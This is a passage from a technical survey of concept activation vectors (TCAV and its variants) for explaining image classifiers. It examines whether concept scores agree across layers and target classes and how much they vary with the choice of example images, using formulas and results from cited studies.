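In other words, adding the concept in the earlier layer must have exactly the same effect as adding it in the later one.

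A single ReLU can break this condition. Suppose $v_1$ adds 2 to a channel just before the ReLU. The output rises by 2 if the channel starts at 3, by 1 if it starts at −1, and not at all if it starts at −5, so no fixed $v_2$ matches all three cases.

The general proof differentiates the condition. Since $v_2$ is constant, it disappears, leaving $f'(a+v_1)=f'(a)$. The slope of $f$ must therefore repeat each time the activation moves by $v_1$. Integrating gives

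$$f(a)=g(a)+Ma+b$$

where $g$ repeats with period $v_1$, $M$ is a matrix and $b$ is a constant. The linear part must be nonzero, because otherwise $v_2$ would be zero.

This condition is demanding, but less unusual than the term "repeating function" suggests. A function that is constant along $v_1$ also counts as repeating, so $g$ can be arbitrarily complicated in other directions. The layers between must treat the concept as a separate quantity added to the rest. The proof also covers every possible activation, whereas an analyst needs consistency only on real photographs. If the channel in the ReLU example is always positive on photographs, the condition holds for every photograph.

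Experiments are therefore needed to show how far real layers depart from it. *Explaining Explainability* reports the error, which is the distance between the two sides of the equation, for "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using small steps along the CAVs. Ordinary CAVs had a lower error than random directions, so the layers share some of the concept. But the error was not zero even after gradient descent had adjusted $v_2$ to minimize it.

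TCAV scores for the same concept and class can contradict each other across layers. Elements is a dataset of drawn shapes in which researchers control every shape, colour and texture. For its class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the CAVs were more than 93% accurate in both. The negative score is more plausible, since making a square look more like a cross should count against the class.

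For real photographs, it is harder to tell which layer is right. In a late layer of ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to have a positive influence on both "tiger" and "leopard", but in earlier layers it appeared to have no effect. Stripes are plausible evidence for a tiger, but leopards have spots. In the melanoma network, "ruler" appeared to favour a malignant diagnosis in one layer and to count against it in another. The accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so it couldn't show which layer was right.

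These contradictions don't mean that the network uses the concept in opposite ways at different depths. For any one photograph, the chain rule gives a direction in the later layer with exactly the same sensitivity as $v_1$:

$$\nabla h_2(f(a))\cdot J(a)\,v_1=\nabla h_1(a)\cdot v_1$$

Here $J(a)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the functions from each layer to the logit. The matching direction $J(a)v_1$ varies by photograph, but the CAV trained in the later layer is fixed. The two scores therefore measure responses to different directions that have the same label.

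*Explaining Explainability* also measures how often layers disagree, using only the scores that pass a significance test. If $q$ is the share of layers in which a TCAV score lies above the average for random CAVs, the consistency score is $|2q-1|$. It is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if six of eight do, and 0 for an even split. The average was 0.868 for 96 concept-class pairs in ResNet-50 and 0.841 for 690 pairs in Elements. If scores in each of eight layers were equally likely to fall above or below the random average, the expected consistency would be 0.27. Still, 14% of the ResNet-50 pairs and 23% of the Elements pairs scored 0.5 or less. The measure doesn't reflect how far a score lies from the random average, so a concept that scores 0.55 in one layer and 0.99 in another counts as perfectly consistent.

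### Training the layers to agree

*Explaining Explainability* recommends computing CAVs in several layers. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, go further and merge them into one "global" CAV per concept. Their method trains three components in turn:

1. An autoencoder for each layer compresses that layer's CAVs to a common length, such as 4,096 numbers, and learns to expand them again.
2. An alignment network moves the compressed CAVs for the same concept closer together across layers. It also moves them away from CAVs trained on two sets of random pictures.
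3. A fusion network uses self-attention to combine the aligned CAVs into one vector.

To score the concept in a particular layer, the method expands the global vector back to that layer's size and computes the usual TCAV score. During training, the fusion network minimises

$$L=\lambda_{\text{var}}\,\text{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_L)+\lambda_{\text{cons}}\,(1-\cos)$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_L$ are the TCAV scores in the different layers and the cosine measures how closely the expanded global CAV matches the aligned one for that layer. He and colleagues weight the variance three times as heavily as the match.

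The experiment covered nine concept-class pairs in each of three networks, with 50 pictures per concept. The spread across layers fell in all 27 cases. The table gives the average score for the class "zebra", with the standard deviation across layers in brackets.

| Network | CAVs | Dotted | Striped | Zigzagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Separate | 0.463 (0.218) | 0.783 (0.185) | 0.647 (0.232) |
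| GoogLeNet | Global | 0.373 (0.019) | 0.699 (0.042) | 0.503 (0.027) |
| ResNet50V2 | Separate | 0.470 (0.063) | 0.593 (0.073) | 0.578 (0.051) |
| ResNet50V2 | Global | 0.479 (0.046) | 0.597 (0.050) | 0.597 (0.049) |
| MobileNetV2 | Separate | 0.484 (0.130) | 0.601 (0.145) | 0.618 (0.095) |
| MobileNetV2 | Global | 0.408 (0.021) | 0.600 (0.017) | 0.628 (0.031) |

Merging the CAVs improves stability most in GoogLeNet, where "striped" remains clearly first. In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" scores slightly higher than "striped" both before and after merging. Merging does not correct this doubtful ranking, but the smaller spread makes it look more certain.

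He and colleagues also attacked the method by altering the "dotted" pictures so that their activations in one GoogLeNet layer resembled those of "striped" pictures. The ordinary TCAV score for "dotted" in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score with the global CAV rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, however, the global score rose by 0.16, more than in the attacked layer. Merging the CAVs seems to have spread some of the damage to other layers. A single attack on one concept is limited evidence of robustness.

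### Agreement and faithfulness

The fusion network was trained to reduce the spread, so the lower spread is not independent evidence that the scores are more faithful. Constant scores would minimize the variance term, and the scores did collapse to about 0.5 across layers when He and colleagues removed the terms that keep the new CAVs similar to the originals.

A milder version of the problem appears in their main results. For the class "honeycomb" in MobileNetV2, "honeycombed" scored 0.572 and "stratified" 0.474 with separate CAVs. With global CAVs they scored 0.511 and 0.508, leaving almost no difference in score between a defining concept and a much less relevant one. The alignment step may contribute, since it separates each concept from random CAVs but not from other concepts.

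He and colleagues count lower scores for unrelated concepts as an improvement, but on TCAV's scale an irrelevant concept should score 0.5. In GoogLeNet, the score for "dotted" fell from 0.463 to 0.373, with very little variation between layers. This would usually suggest that dots consistently count against "zebra", but the experiment doesn't test whether they do. With global CAVs, the concept map for "striped" covers more of the zebra and less of the sky, but He and colleagues show only a few examples and don't measure the improvement.

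Disagreement between layers can also warn that concept scores are unreliable. Schrouff and colleagues' bar-orientation network barely uses colour, and the concept's apparent influence changed direction in the last of the three layers. A method that made the layers agree would have removed this warning without making colour any more relevant.

In other cases, better agreement between layers could be a real gain. The BAM object network uses birds, but the conv3 CAV hardly reflects this. Merging CAVs could make the conv3 score more accurate if it brought in useful information from deeper layers. It could equally make the deeper scores worse by mixing in poor CAVs from shallow layers. BAM could distinguish these outcomes because a real improvement from global CAVs should move the sign-based MCS towards 0.5 in every layer, whereas only flattening the scores would bring the layers together at some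 other value.

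## Does the explanation hold from one target class to another?

An analyst can use the same CAV for stripes to explain "zebra", "tiger" or any other class, because training it requires only striped and random pictures. Changing the target class changes the gradient, which comes from a different output. It usually changes the photographs too, since TCAV, ICS and Visual-TCAV all summarise a class over its own images. Visual-TCAV also rescales each class's attributions to a different total. Its concept map for a given photograph is the same for every class, so any difference between two classes' scores on that photograph comes from IG and the rescaling.

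De Santis and colleagues compare classes on single photographs. When a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. In a photograph of a church interior, the concept "arches" mattered about equally to the classes "vault" and "altar", so the concept doesn't explain why the network would choose one class over the other.

### Raising the logit while lowering the probability

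Suppose a network is unsure whether a photograph shows a zebra or a tiger, and stripes are evidence for both:

| | Zebra | Tiger | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity of the logit to stripes | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Sensitivity of the probability to stripes | −0.05 | 0.36 | −0.31 |

The last row uses the earlier formula for the sensitivity of a probability, rearranged as in *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations:

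$$\nabla p_k\cdot v = p_k\Big(S_k-\sum_j p_j S_j\Big)$$

A concept raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit faster than the probability-weighted average across all classes. Here the average rate is 2.1, just above zebra's 2. Adding one full unit of stripes raises the zebra logit by 2, but zebra's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.31 because the tiger logit rises more.

On a clearer photograph, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the average is 1.9 and stripes raise the probability of zebra. The sign of the effect on probability can therefore differ between two photographs of the same class, even when their logit sensitivities are identical. A TCAV score computed from logits would count both as positive.

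The probability sensitivities always add up to zero across classes, since any rise in one class's probability is matched by an equal total fall in the others. Logit sensitivities have no such limit, so a concept could get a TCAV score of 1 for every class.

TCAV software doesn't always distinguish a class's logit from its probability. The documentation of a TCAV library from the research project DEEL describes a positive sensitivity as an increase in the class's probability, but the formula beneath uses the logit. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Gradient of activation arrays*, a user quotes TCAV code with a comment that the gradient points towards a lower class probability. If the comment is accurate, that code doesn't use the logit gradient that Kim and colleagues define, and the two versions would give conflicting results for stripes in the example.

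Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 also scored fairly high for level 1, and the doctor they consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight for level 1. But the score reflects only their effect on level 1's logit. If aneurysms raise level 2's logit even faster, weakening their effect on level 1's logit would make the mistake more common. The analyst needs the sensitivities for both levels on the same images before deciding what to change.

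There is better evidence about competing classes from pixel attributions. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated experiments on a method that subtracts the other classes' explanations from the target's:

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}}=\phi^t-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^s,\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

Here $\phi^t$ is the explanation for class $t$'s logit, and $\alpha_s$ is class $s$'s share of the total probability of all classes other than $t$. With plain gradients, the result is proportional to the gradient of the probability. For stripes and zebra, the result is $2-(0.8\times3-0.2\times1)=-0.2$.

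In nine ImageNet networks, small pixel changes that followed the ordinary explanation raised the target class's logit, while changes that followed the weighted one raised its probability and the network's accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues also tested a VGG16 trained on bird species, using photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. On average, that species had 29% of the top two species' combined probability. When they blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as supporting it, its share rose to 46% with the ordinary explanation and 76% with the weighted one. The regions that supported a species' logit often weren't the ones that distinguished it from the most similar alternative.

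Visser and colleagues also found that a concept's importance can depend on which rival class the target is compared with. They split each concept's effect on the difference between the two classes' logits into a part from the target and a part from the rival. When "beagle" was compared with "English foxhound", one concept that their algorithm had extracted for "beagle" favoured "English foxhound". Another was important for "beagle" overall but had little effect on this comparison. When the rival was "Rhodesian ridgeback", which the network confuses with "beagle" less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle".

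They then removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. Removing concepts ranked by their effect on the pair changed the difference in logits more than removing randomly chosen concepts or those ranked by ordinary importance. The advantage over ordinary importance was larger when the ranking put evidence for the rival class first.

### Basketball and zebra

Schrouff and colleagues scored concepts for "zebra" and "basketball" in the last layer of EfficientNet-B3, with the same number of photographs and the same baseline for both classes. Some concepts got very different TCAV scores in the two classes, but ICS gave no sign that the network used them in either:

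| Class | Concept | TCAV score | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Zigzagged | 0.0002 | Overlaps scores from shuffled labels |
| Zebra | Dotted | 0.176 | Overlaps scores from shuffled labels |
| Basketball | Perceived gender | 0.85 | Indistinguishable from shuffled labels |
| Basketball | Perceived race | 0.91 | Indistinguishable from shuffled labels |
| Basketball | Ball, hoop, floor, jersey | 1 for each | Ball highest, then hoop, then floor and jersey |

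The TCAV score for gender depends on an arbitrary choice of direction. The gender CAV contrasts pictures of men with pictures of women, and reversing it would change a score of 0.85 to 0.15. ICS doesn't change when the CAV is reversed.

The ICS result for race is weaker evidence than the one for gender. The classifier behind the race CAV was 75% accurate, compared with 94% for gender and about 99% for the four game concepts. ICS shrinks when the CAV differs from the true direction. Schrouff and colleagues took the pictures from an image search and judged skin tone by appearance, and gender by appearance, captions and web links. They compared basketball players with other basketball players to limit differences in clothing and background, but some differences may have remained.

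The scores also depend on which photographs the class contains. Many of ImageNet's basketball pictures show only a ball, which helps to explain why "ball" scored so highly. Pictures without a player can't show whether the network responds to a player's gender or race. An average over the class could also hide an effect that raises the score for one group and lowers it for another. Schrouff and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores as well as averages, which makes such cancellation easier to notice.

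They warn that the network's correct answers on a few hand-picked photographs can't rule out a bias either. To test for one, they would need pairs of photographs that differ only in the player's perceived gender or race.

### A class recognised by what is missing

De Santis and colleagues used the tagged pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras to check their scores separately for each class. Each tag is a letter (C for cucumber, T for taxi or Z for zebra) in a coloured square of random size and position. The five networks were trained on sets with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pictures, and the test set had 200 wrongly tagged pictures per class. Accuracy on these pictures should stay high if a network relies on the object and fall if it relies on the tag.

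For the object CAVs, the negative examples were pictures of the other two classes with random tags. For the tag CAVs, they were pictures from all three classes with the other two tags. The table shows what happened as the share of tagged training pictures rose, with concept attributions from the last convolutional layer:

| Class | Wrong tag | Accuracy | Concept attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | T | Fell fastest, with most errors going to "taxi" | Fell for the cucumber, rose for T |
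| Taxi | Z | Stayed high until all training pictures had tags | Followed the accuracy, ending near zero for the taxi |
| Zebra | C | Fell | Fell for the zebra, rose for C |

The scores follow the accuracy in all three classes, which is good evidence that Visual-TCAV can detect a shift from objects to tags. But the test is easier for taxis than for cucumbers. The networks relied little on the Z tag, so a picture of a taxi with a Z contains no strong evidence for another class. High accuracy on these pictures shows that a network can recognise a taxi without its usual tag, but not that it would still recognise one if the picture contained a C.

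Z also scores close to zero in the network trained with tags on every picture. This is correct because two tags are enough to tell three classes apart, and this network recognises zebras by the absence of a C or a T, whether or not there is a Z. Grad-CAM and IG on the pixels highlighted the whole picture rather than the Z.

What the score leaves out is the network's actual reason for answering "zebra". Suppose the zebra logit is

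$$z=4-6c-6t$$

where $c$ and $t$ are 1 if the picture contains that tag and 0 if it doesn't. With a zero baseline, the logit starts at 4. A zebra with a Z also has a logit of 4, so there is no change to attribute and every concept scores zero, however confident the network is. A zebra with a C has a logit of −2. IG gives C an attribution of −6, but Visual-TCAV discards it, so C scores zero, just as an irrelevant tag would.

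Another baseline wouldn't solve this. If the baseline has $c$ and $t$ at one third, its logit is 0, and on a zebra with a Z, IG gives the missing C an attribution of $(0-\tfrac13)\times(-6)=2$. But Visual-TCAV multiplies attributions by the concept map, which should be close to zero where there is no C, so this attribution is lost. ICS can give the missing C a positive attribution, because the picture has less C than the baseline and the sensitivity to C is negative, so their product is positive. TCAV can't measure the missing C's contribution, but it can at least give C a score near 0 for "zebra".

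De Santis and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to judge from the explanations whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with IG. This test included only cucumbers and taxis, for which the correct answer was clear, so the comparison leaves out the class where this weakness appears.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, found that ordinary ImageNet networks also use the absence of a concept as evidence. For each channel in the final layer, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted in a patch that the channel responded to least. In VGG19 the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94, whereas a random patch lowered it only to 2.68. In their ResNet-50 examples, channels important for one dog breed were suppressed by features of similar breeds. They looked at individual channels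 rather than CAVs, so the results don't show how often concept scores miss such evidence.

Explanations usually miss these concepts because pictures of a class rarely contain the things whose absence identifies it. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the target class's attributions on pictures from other classes and look for negative values. An analyst could do the same with concepts by scoring C for "zebra" on pictures of tagged cucumbers, if the method keeps the sign of the attributions.

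Their experiment with skin-lesion photographs shows why this can matter. They trained a network on data in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. A standard correction penalised the network for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. But when malignant lesions had the patch, the corrected network recognised only 17% of them, apparently because it still used a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising the network for that as well raised the figure to 43%.

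### Explanations for 1,000 classes

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) tested explanations for every class in ImageNet. For each class, their method takes up to 60 images that the network assigns to that class, keeps the activations with positive attributions, and reduces them to six concepts. It illustrates each concept with the image crop that matches it best. To test the explanation, they joined the six crops into one picture and checked whether the network assigned it to the class.

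Crops from images of the class might pass simply because they contain recognisable pieces of the object. Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore repeated the test with crops only from images that the network assigns to other classes. The table gives the share of the 1,000 classes that pass:

| Network | Any images, earlier layer | Any images, last convolutional layer | Other classes' images, earlier layer | Other classes' images, last convolutional layer |
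|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.3% | 94.1% | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| ResNet34 | 34.3% | 92.5% | 20.0% | 65.4% |
| ResNet50, robust training | 22.0% | 72.8% | 14.0% | 42.9% |

Even the lowest figure is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. But an explanation method that works for most classes can still fail for hundreds of others. With ResNet50's earlier layer, 437 classes fail even the easier test. The gap between the layers is harder to interpret because the crops are 74 pixels wide for the last layer and 32 for the earlier one. The last layer's crops therefore cover more than five times the area and could contain more of the object.

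A pass shows that the six concepts together are enough for the class, but not how much each contributes, which ICS and Visual-TCAV are meant to measure. A failure is also ambiguous, because a stack of six crops doesn't look like a photograph and may lack an overall shape that the network needs.

The explanation for "Alaskan malamute" in the robust ResNet50 failed because its concepts described a more generic dog. The network gave the combined picture a probability of 0.14 for malamute and 0.37 for Eskimo dog. Herdt and Otero Baguer then trained a linear classifier to separate malamute activations from "Siberian husky" activations, and extracted concepts from the malamute side. With these six concepts, the probability of malamute rose to 0.50.

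The new concepts included grass and what looked like the tops of human heads, neither of which is a feature of the breed. To test the human-head concept, they pasted a person into 60 pictures that the network had classified as huskies. The average probability of malamute rose from 0.20 to 0.27, but fell slightly when they pasted in a black shape instead. This supports the explanation, although the person came from a picture that the network had classified as a malamute, so the pasted region may have contained other evidence for malamute.

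They tested the contrasts more widely by moving the activations of one class along the direction that should lead to another, using the best of ten distances. In the earlier layer, the prediction switched to the intended class, with a probability of at least 0.1, for 79.5% of class pairs in the robust ResNet50, 34.3% in the ordinary ResNet50 and 29.1% in ResNet34. The robust network did best on this test but worst on the crop test in the same layer, so the share of classes with a successful explanation depends on the test as well as the network.

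### How many classes the tests cover

Tests that cover many classes mostly use concepts found by an algorithm. Those that use concepts chosen by people cover far fewer:

| Test | Coverage | Source of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| De Santis and colleagues, baseline and path steps | 5 classes, one concept each | People |
| De Santis and colleagues, deletion | 49 concept-class pairs | People |
| Schrouff and colleagues, ImageNet | 2 classes, with 5 and 6 concepts | People |
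| Visser and colleagues, deletion | 202 class pairs | Algorithm |
| Herdt and Otero Baguer, combined crops | 1,000 classes, 6 concepts each | Algorithm |

The tests of Visual-TCAV's baseline and path steps pair each concept with only one class, which it should strongly support. They therefore can't show whether changing the baseline would alter for which class "striped" matters most.

Weak concepts could behave differently because discarding negative attributions turns noise into a positive score. If a concept's attribution is 0.02 on one picture and −0.02 on the next, the signed average is 0 but the positive-only average is 0.01. A baseline that doubled the noise would double the positive-only average, even though the concept still had no consistent effect.

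When a concept is absent from a picture, its score should stay near zero with any baseline if the concept map stays blank. The tests of baselines and path steps include no such pictures. Testing a concept that clearly opposes the class would be even less informative, because if all its attributions are negative, it scores zero with every baseline and any number of steps. The score would look perfectly stable but miss the concept's effect entirely.

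Adding such concepts to the tests would take little extra computation. De Santis and colleagues report that the running time for a class hardly depends on how many concepts they score at once, because they reuse the same IG values for every concept. They could score their five existing concepts for all five classes without collecting more images. That would give 25 pairs instead of 5, including "waffled" for zebra and "striped" for French horn, where a reliable method should find little or nothing.

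## How much of the variation comes from the choice of example images?

An analyst who repeats a TCAV analysis with new random images gets a new CAV and usually a new score. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a concept that scores 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which changes the usual reading from "supports the class" to "no consistent effect". Differences between architectures, classes or settings mean little until the analyst knows how large this variation is. If scores from repeated runs of one analysis have a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.14. Two networks with the same true score would then get scores that differ by 0.2 or more about 16% of the time.

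Two groups have analysed this variation mathematically. They agree about how the CAV itself behaves, but their advice conflicts. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training a single CAV on all the images and replacing the sign count with a smooth function.

### More random pictures make the CAV steadier

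Concept pictures are scarce and random ones are cheap, so Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept pictures fixed and let the number of random pictures, $N$, grow. They define a CAV's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries. For the difference of means, the result is exact:

$$\text{Var}(v)=\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{N}$$

Here $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the layer's activations across random pictures. Using ten times as many random pictures divides the CAV's variance by 10 and its standard deviation by about 3.2.

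Their main theorem gives the same $1/N$ rate for CAVs from logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. It has four conditions. Some random pictures must lie beyond the average concept picture in every direction of activation space. The classifier's intercept must fall at a suitable rate as random pictures increasingly outnumber concept pictures. The CAV must approach one fixed vector as $N$ grows, and extreme activations must be rare.

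The theorem gives the speed at which the CAV approaches a fixed vector, but it assumes that the CAV does approach one, which is a good part of what an analyst would like to know. It also describes the limit of large $N$ in a layer of fixed size, whereas analysts often have far fewer images than activations. The experiments are therefore at least as important as the proof.

Wenkmann and Garreau varied $N$ from 10 to 300. At each value they trained 50 CAVs, each with a new random set from a pool of at least 1,000 examples, measured their variance, and repeated the procedure ten times. They tested four image networks (ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and ViT-B/16), a small network that predicts income from census data, two language models applied to film reviews, and two models that combine images with text. The CAV's variance fell roughly as $1/N$ in all of these models, though more slowly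 in some.

"Roughly" covers a large difference between ways of computing the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form $a/N+b$, where $b$ is the variance that remains however many random pictures the analyst adds. These are the fits for three texture concepts in an early-to-middle layer of ResNet-50, with the values they imply:

| CAV method | Fitted variance | At $N=30$ | At $N=300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
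| Difference of means | $7.24/N+0.011$ | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | $7.71/N+0.100$ | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Linear classifier with hinge loss | $3.01/N+0.488$ | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Using ten times as many random images reduces the variance by 86% with the difference of means but by only 15% with the hinge loss, the default in the original TCAV code. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance declines as $1/N$ with the hinge loss too, so the small reduction needs another explanation. The random sets may be too small for the theorem to apply, or randomness in training may add further variance.

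They tested other implementation choices only in the income network. The layer, the scaling of the activations, the strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights) and the optimiser all changed the size of the variance but not its downward trend. Changing the random seed that initialises the classifier made almost no difference, so most of the variation there came from the random census records, which take the place of images in this network. Stronger regularisation made the CAVs vary less. This may be partly because regularisation shrinks the weights, and a shorter vector has a smaller variance even if its direction is no more stable.

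The concept pictures contribute variance as well, which Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem leaves out because it holds them fixed. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random samples. For the difference of means, the covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_{\text{concept}}}{n}+\frac{\Sigma_{\text{random}}}{N}$$

where $n$ is the number of concept pictures. If both kinds of picture vary equally, an analyst with 30 of each can cut the variance by 45% by using 300 random pictures. An unlimited supply would cut it by only 50%. After that, only more concept pictures help. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples in a separate experiment, larger sets generally gave steadier CAVs and sensitivities for images, text and census data alike, but the TCAV score improved less regularly.

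### Why the TCAV score can stay unsteady

The variance of the conceptual sensitivity also falls as $1/N$, but TCAV keeps only the sign. Suppose a zebra picture has a true sensitivity of $\mu$, and the estimate varies around it with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt N$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a positive sign is

$$P(S>0)=\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

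where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. For a picture with $\mu=0$, the chance is 50% at every $N$. For one with $\mu=0.1\sigma$, it is 62% with 10 random pictures, 84% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000. Wenkmann and Garreau call such pictures borderline points. Strictly, only those at exactly zero keep the variance up for ever, but a slow decline can easily look like a plateau in an experiment that stops at 300.

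Scoring more zebra pictures may not make the TCAV score more stable, because all the pictures share one CAV and their directional derivatives can change sign together. The score's standard deviation would be 0.035 if 200 borderline pictures flipped independently, but 0.5 if they all flipped together.

Wenkmann and Garreau report that in most settings the score's variance stays about constant as $N$ grows. The level of that variance matters more to an analyst, and it varies widely in their fits. For the texture concepts in ResNet-50, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04 with logistic regression and 0.02 with the difference of means. In a middle layer of the language model BERT, the standard deviation is 0.15 with logistic regression. For the concept "male" in one layer of the income network, it reaches 0.31 with the hinge loss. A drop from 0.7 to 0.5 between runs would therefore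 be unremarkable for "male" in the income network but unusual for stripes in ResNet-50.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the TCAV score over several runs, as Kim and colleagues do. Averaging $s$ independent scores divides the variance by $s$. When Wenkmann and Garreau split 2,000 random pictures into more subsets, the average score became steadier even though each subset was smaller. They therefore advise using several runs of modest size to get a stable TCAV score. If the CAV itself must be stable, for example to steer a model or remove a bias, they recommend putting as many random pictures as possible into one run and using the difference of means.

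Runs that reuse the same concept pictures share any error those pictures cause, so averaging the runs can't remove it. If the concept is stripes, for example, the average approaches the score for that particular set of striped pictures.

### A smooth score instead of a sign

Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the example images changes the result as well as its variance. Suppose an image's true sensitivity is positive and twice the standard error of an estimate that uses all the examples. A single CAV trained on all the examples then gives the right sign 98% of the time. If the analyst splits the examples into ten runs, the standard error in each run is $\sqrt{10}$ times larger, and the sign is right only 74% of the time. Adding more runs of the same size makes the average more precise, but it still converges to 0.74.

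Their alternative, α-TCAV, replaces the count of positive signs over a class's $m$ pictures with

$$\alpha\text{-TCAV}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\big(\alpha\,S(x_i)\big)$$

A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1 and a strongly negative one as nearly 0, but a sensitivity near zero counts as about 0.5. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how sharp the transition is. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every score approaches 0.5, and as $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the original TCAV score.

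The amount of noise differs from picture to picture, so a single $\alpha$ rarely suits a whole class. Schnoor and colleagues divide each sensitivity by its own standard error, $\tau_i$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

They derive two values for $\kappa$. Setting $\kappa=1$ gives the score $\alpha^\dagger$, in which each picture contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior expectation about the sign. Setting $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives $\alpha^*$, which has the same expected value as the average over $s$ separate runs. Under the normal model, its variance is never larger than that of the average, and for a neutral picture the variance is about a third smaller.

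The standard error is easy to estimate for the difference of means. By the covariance formula above, if $g_i$ is the picture's gradient and $a$ an example's activation,

$$\tau_i^2=\frac{\text{Var}_{\text{concept}}(g_i\cdot a)}{n}+\frac{\text{Var}_{\text{random}}(g_i\cdot a)}{N}$$

This takes one dot product per example and no large covariance matrix. If the dot products have a standard deviation of 0.6 over 30 concept pictures and 0.8 over 500 random ones, $\tau_i$ is 0.115, and the concept pictures account for 90% of the variance. The guarantee for $\alpha^*$ assumes the true covariance, so it may not hold exactly when the covariance is estimated.

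The four zebra pictures from the first section, with sensitivities of 0.90, 0.20, 0.01 and −0.01, illustrate the effect. Suppose each has a standard error of 0.02, and a new CAV shifts all four sensitivities by that amount:

| Score | Original CAV | All shifted by +0.02 | All shifted by −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| $\alpha^*$, matching five runs | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

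### What each piece of advice stabilises

The normal model lets us compare the methods directly. The next table gives the expected score for one picture, with the standard deviation in brackets, when the analyst has a fixed number of examples and may split them into ten runs. In the last column, as before, the true sensitivity is twice the standard error of its estimate when all the examples are used.

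| Method | Neutral picture | Positive picture |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, sign only | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.98 (0.15) |
| Ten CAVs, average of the signs | 0.50 (0.16) | 0.74 (0.14) |
| One CAV, $\alpha^*$ | 0.50 (0.13) | 0.74 (0.10) |
| One CAV, $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.92 (0.13) |

Splitting the examples makes the score for a neutral picture much steadier. For the positive picture, it hardly reduces the spread and moves the score a long way towards 0.5. Averaging over runs therefore makes an analyst less likely to read a strong effect into an irrelevant concept, but it also makes real but modest effects look weaker. $\alpha^*$ has the same benefit and drawback, with less noise and only one CAV. $\alpha^\dagger$ preserves more of the real effect, but its scores for neutral pictures vary more.

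More data doesn't stabilise Schnoor and colleagues' own $\alpha^\dagger$ score for a neutral concept either, despite their criticism of TCAV. As the number of examples grows, the estimated sensitivity of a neutral picture shrinks towards zero, but its standard error shrinks equally fast, so the ratio never settles and the score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The 0.29 in the table is the standard deviation of that uniform distribution, and it doesn't depend on the number of examples. If $\alpha$ stayed fixed as the number of examples grew, the score would settle at 0.5, but the analyst would have to justify the value chosen for $\alpha$.

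Neither setting makes the score reflect the size of an effect. Sensitivities of 0.001 and 0.9 both score near 1 if their standard errors are small enough. For the same reason, α-TCAV would probably not have corrected the misleading colour scores in Schrouff and colleagues' bar-orientation network.

Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of labelled bird photographs. They trained a new classifier on top of a fixed ResNet-18, using three seeds, and scored ten attributes for ten species. They used 40, 160 or 400 examples and redrew them 250 times in each setting. To compare with repeated runs, they split the examples into five batches.

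$\alpha^*$ had the lowest variance of the four methods and closely reproduced the average over five runs, as the theory predicts. The original TCAV score was the most variable. Smoothing hardly changed the concept rankings, so it adds little when the attributes are well separated and an analyst only wants to know which one ranks first. The variance of the class score also fell with more examples for every method, including the original TCAV, though generally more slowly than $1/N$. The plateau that Wenkmann and Garreau describe evidently does not always occur.

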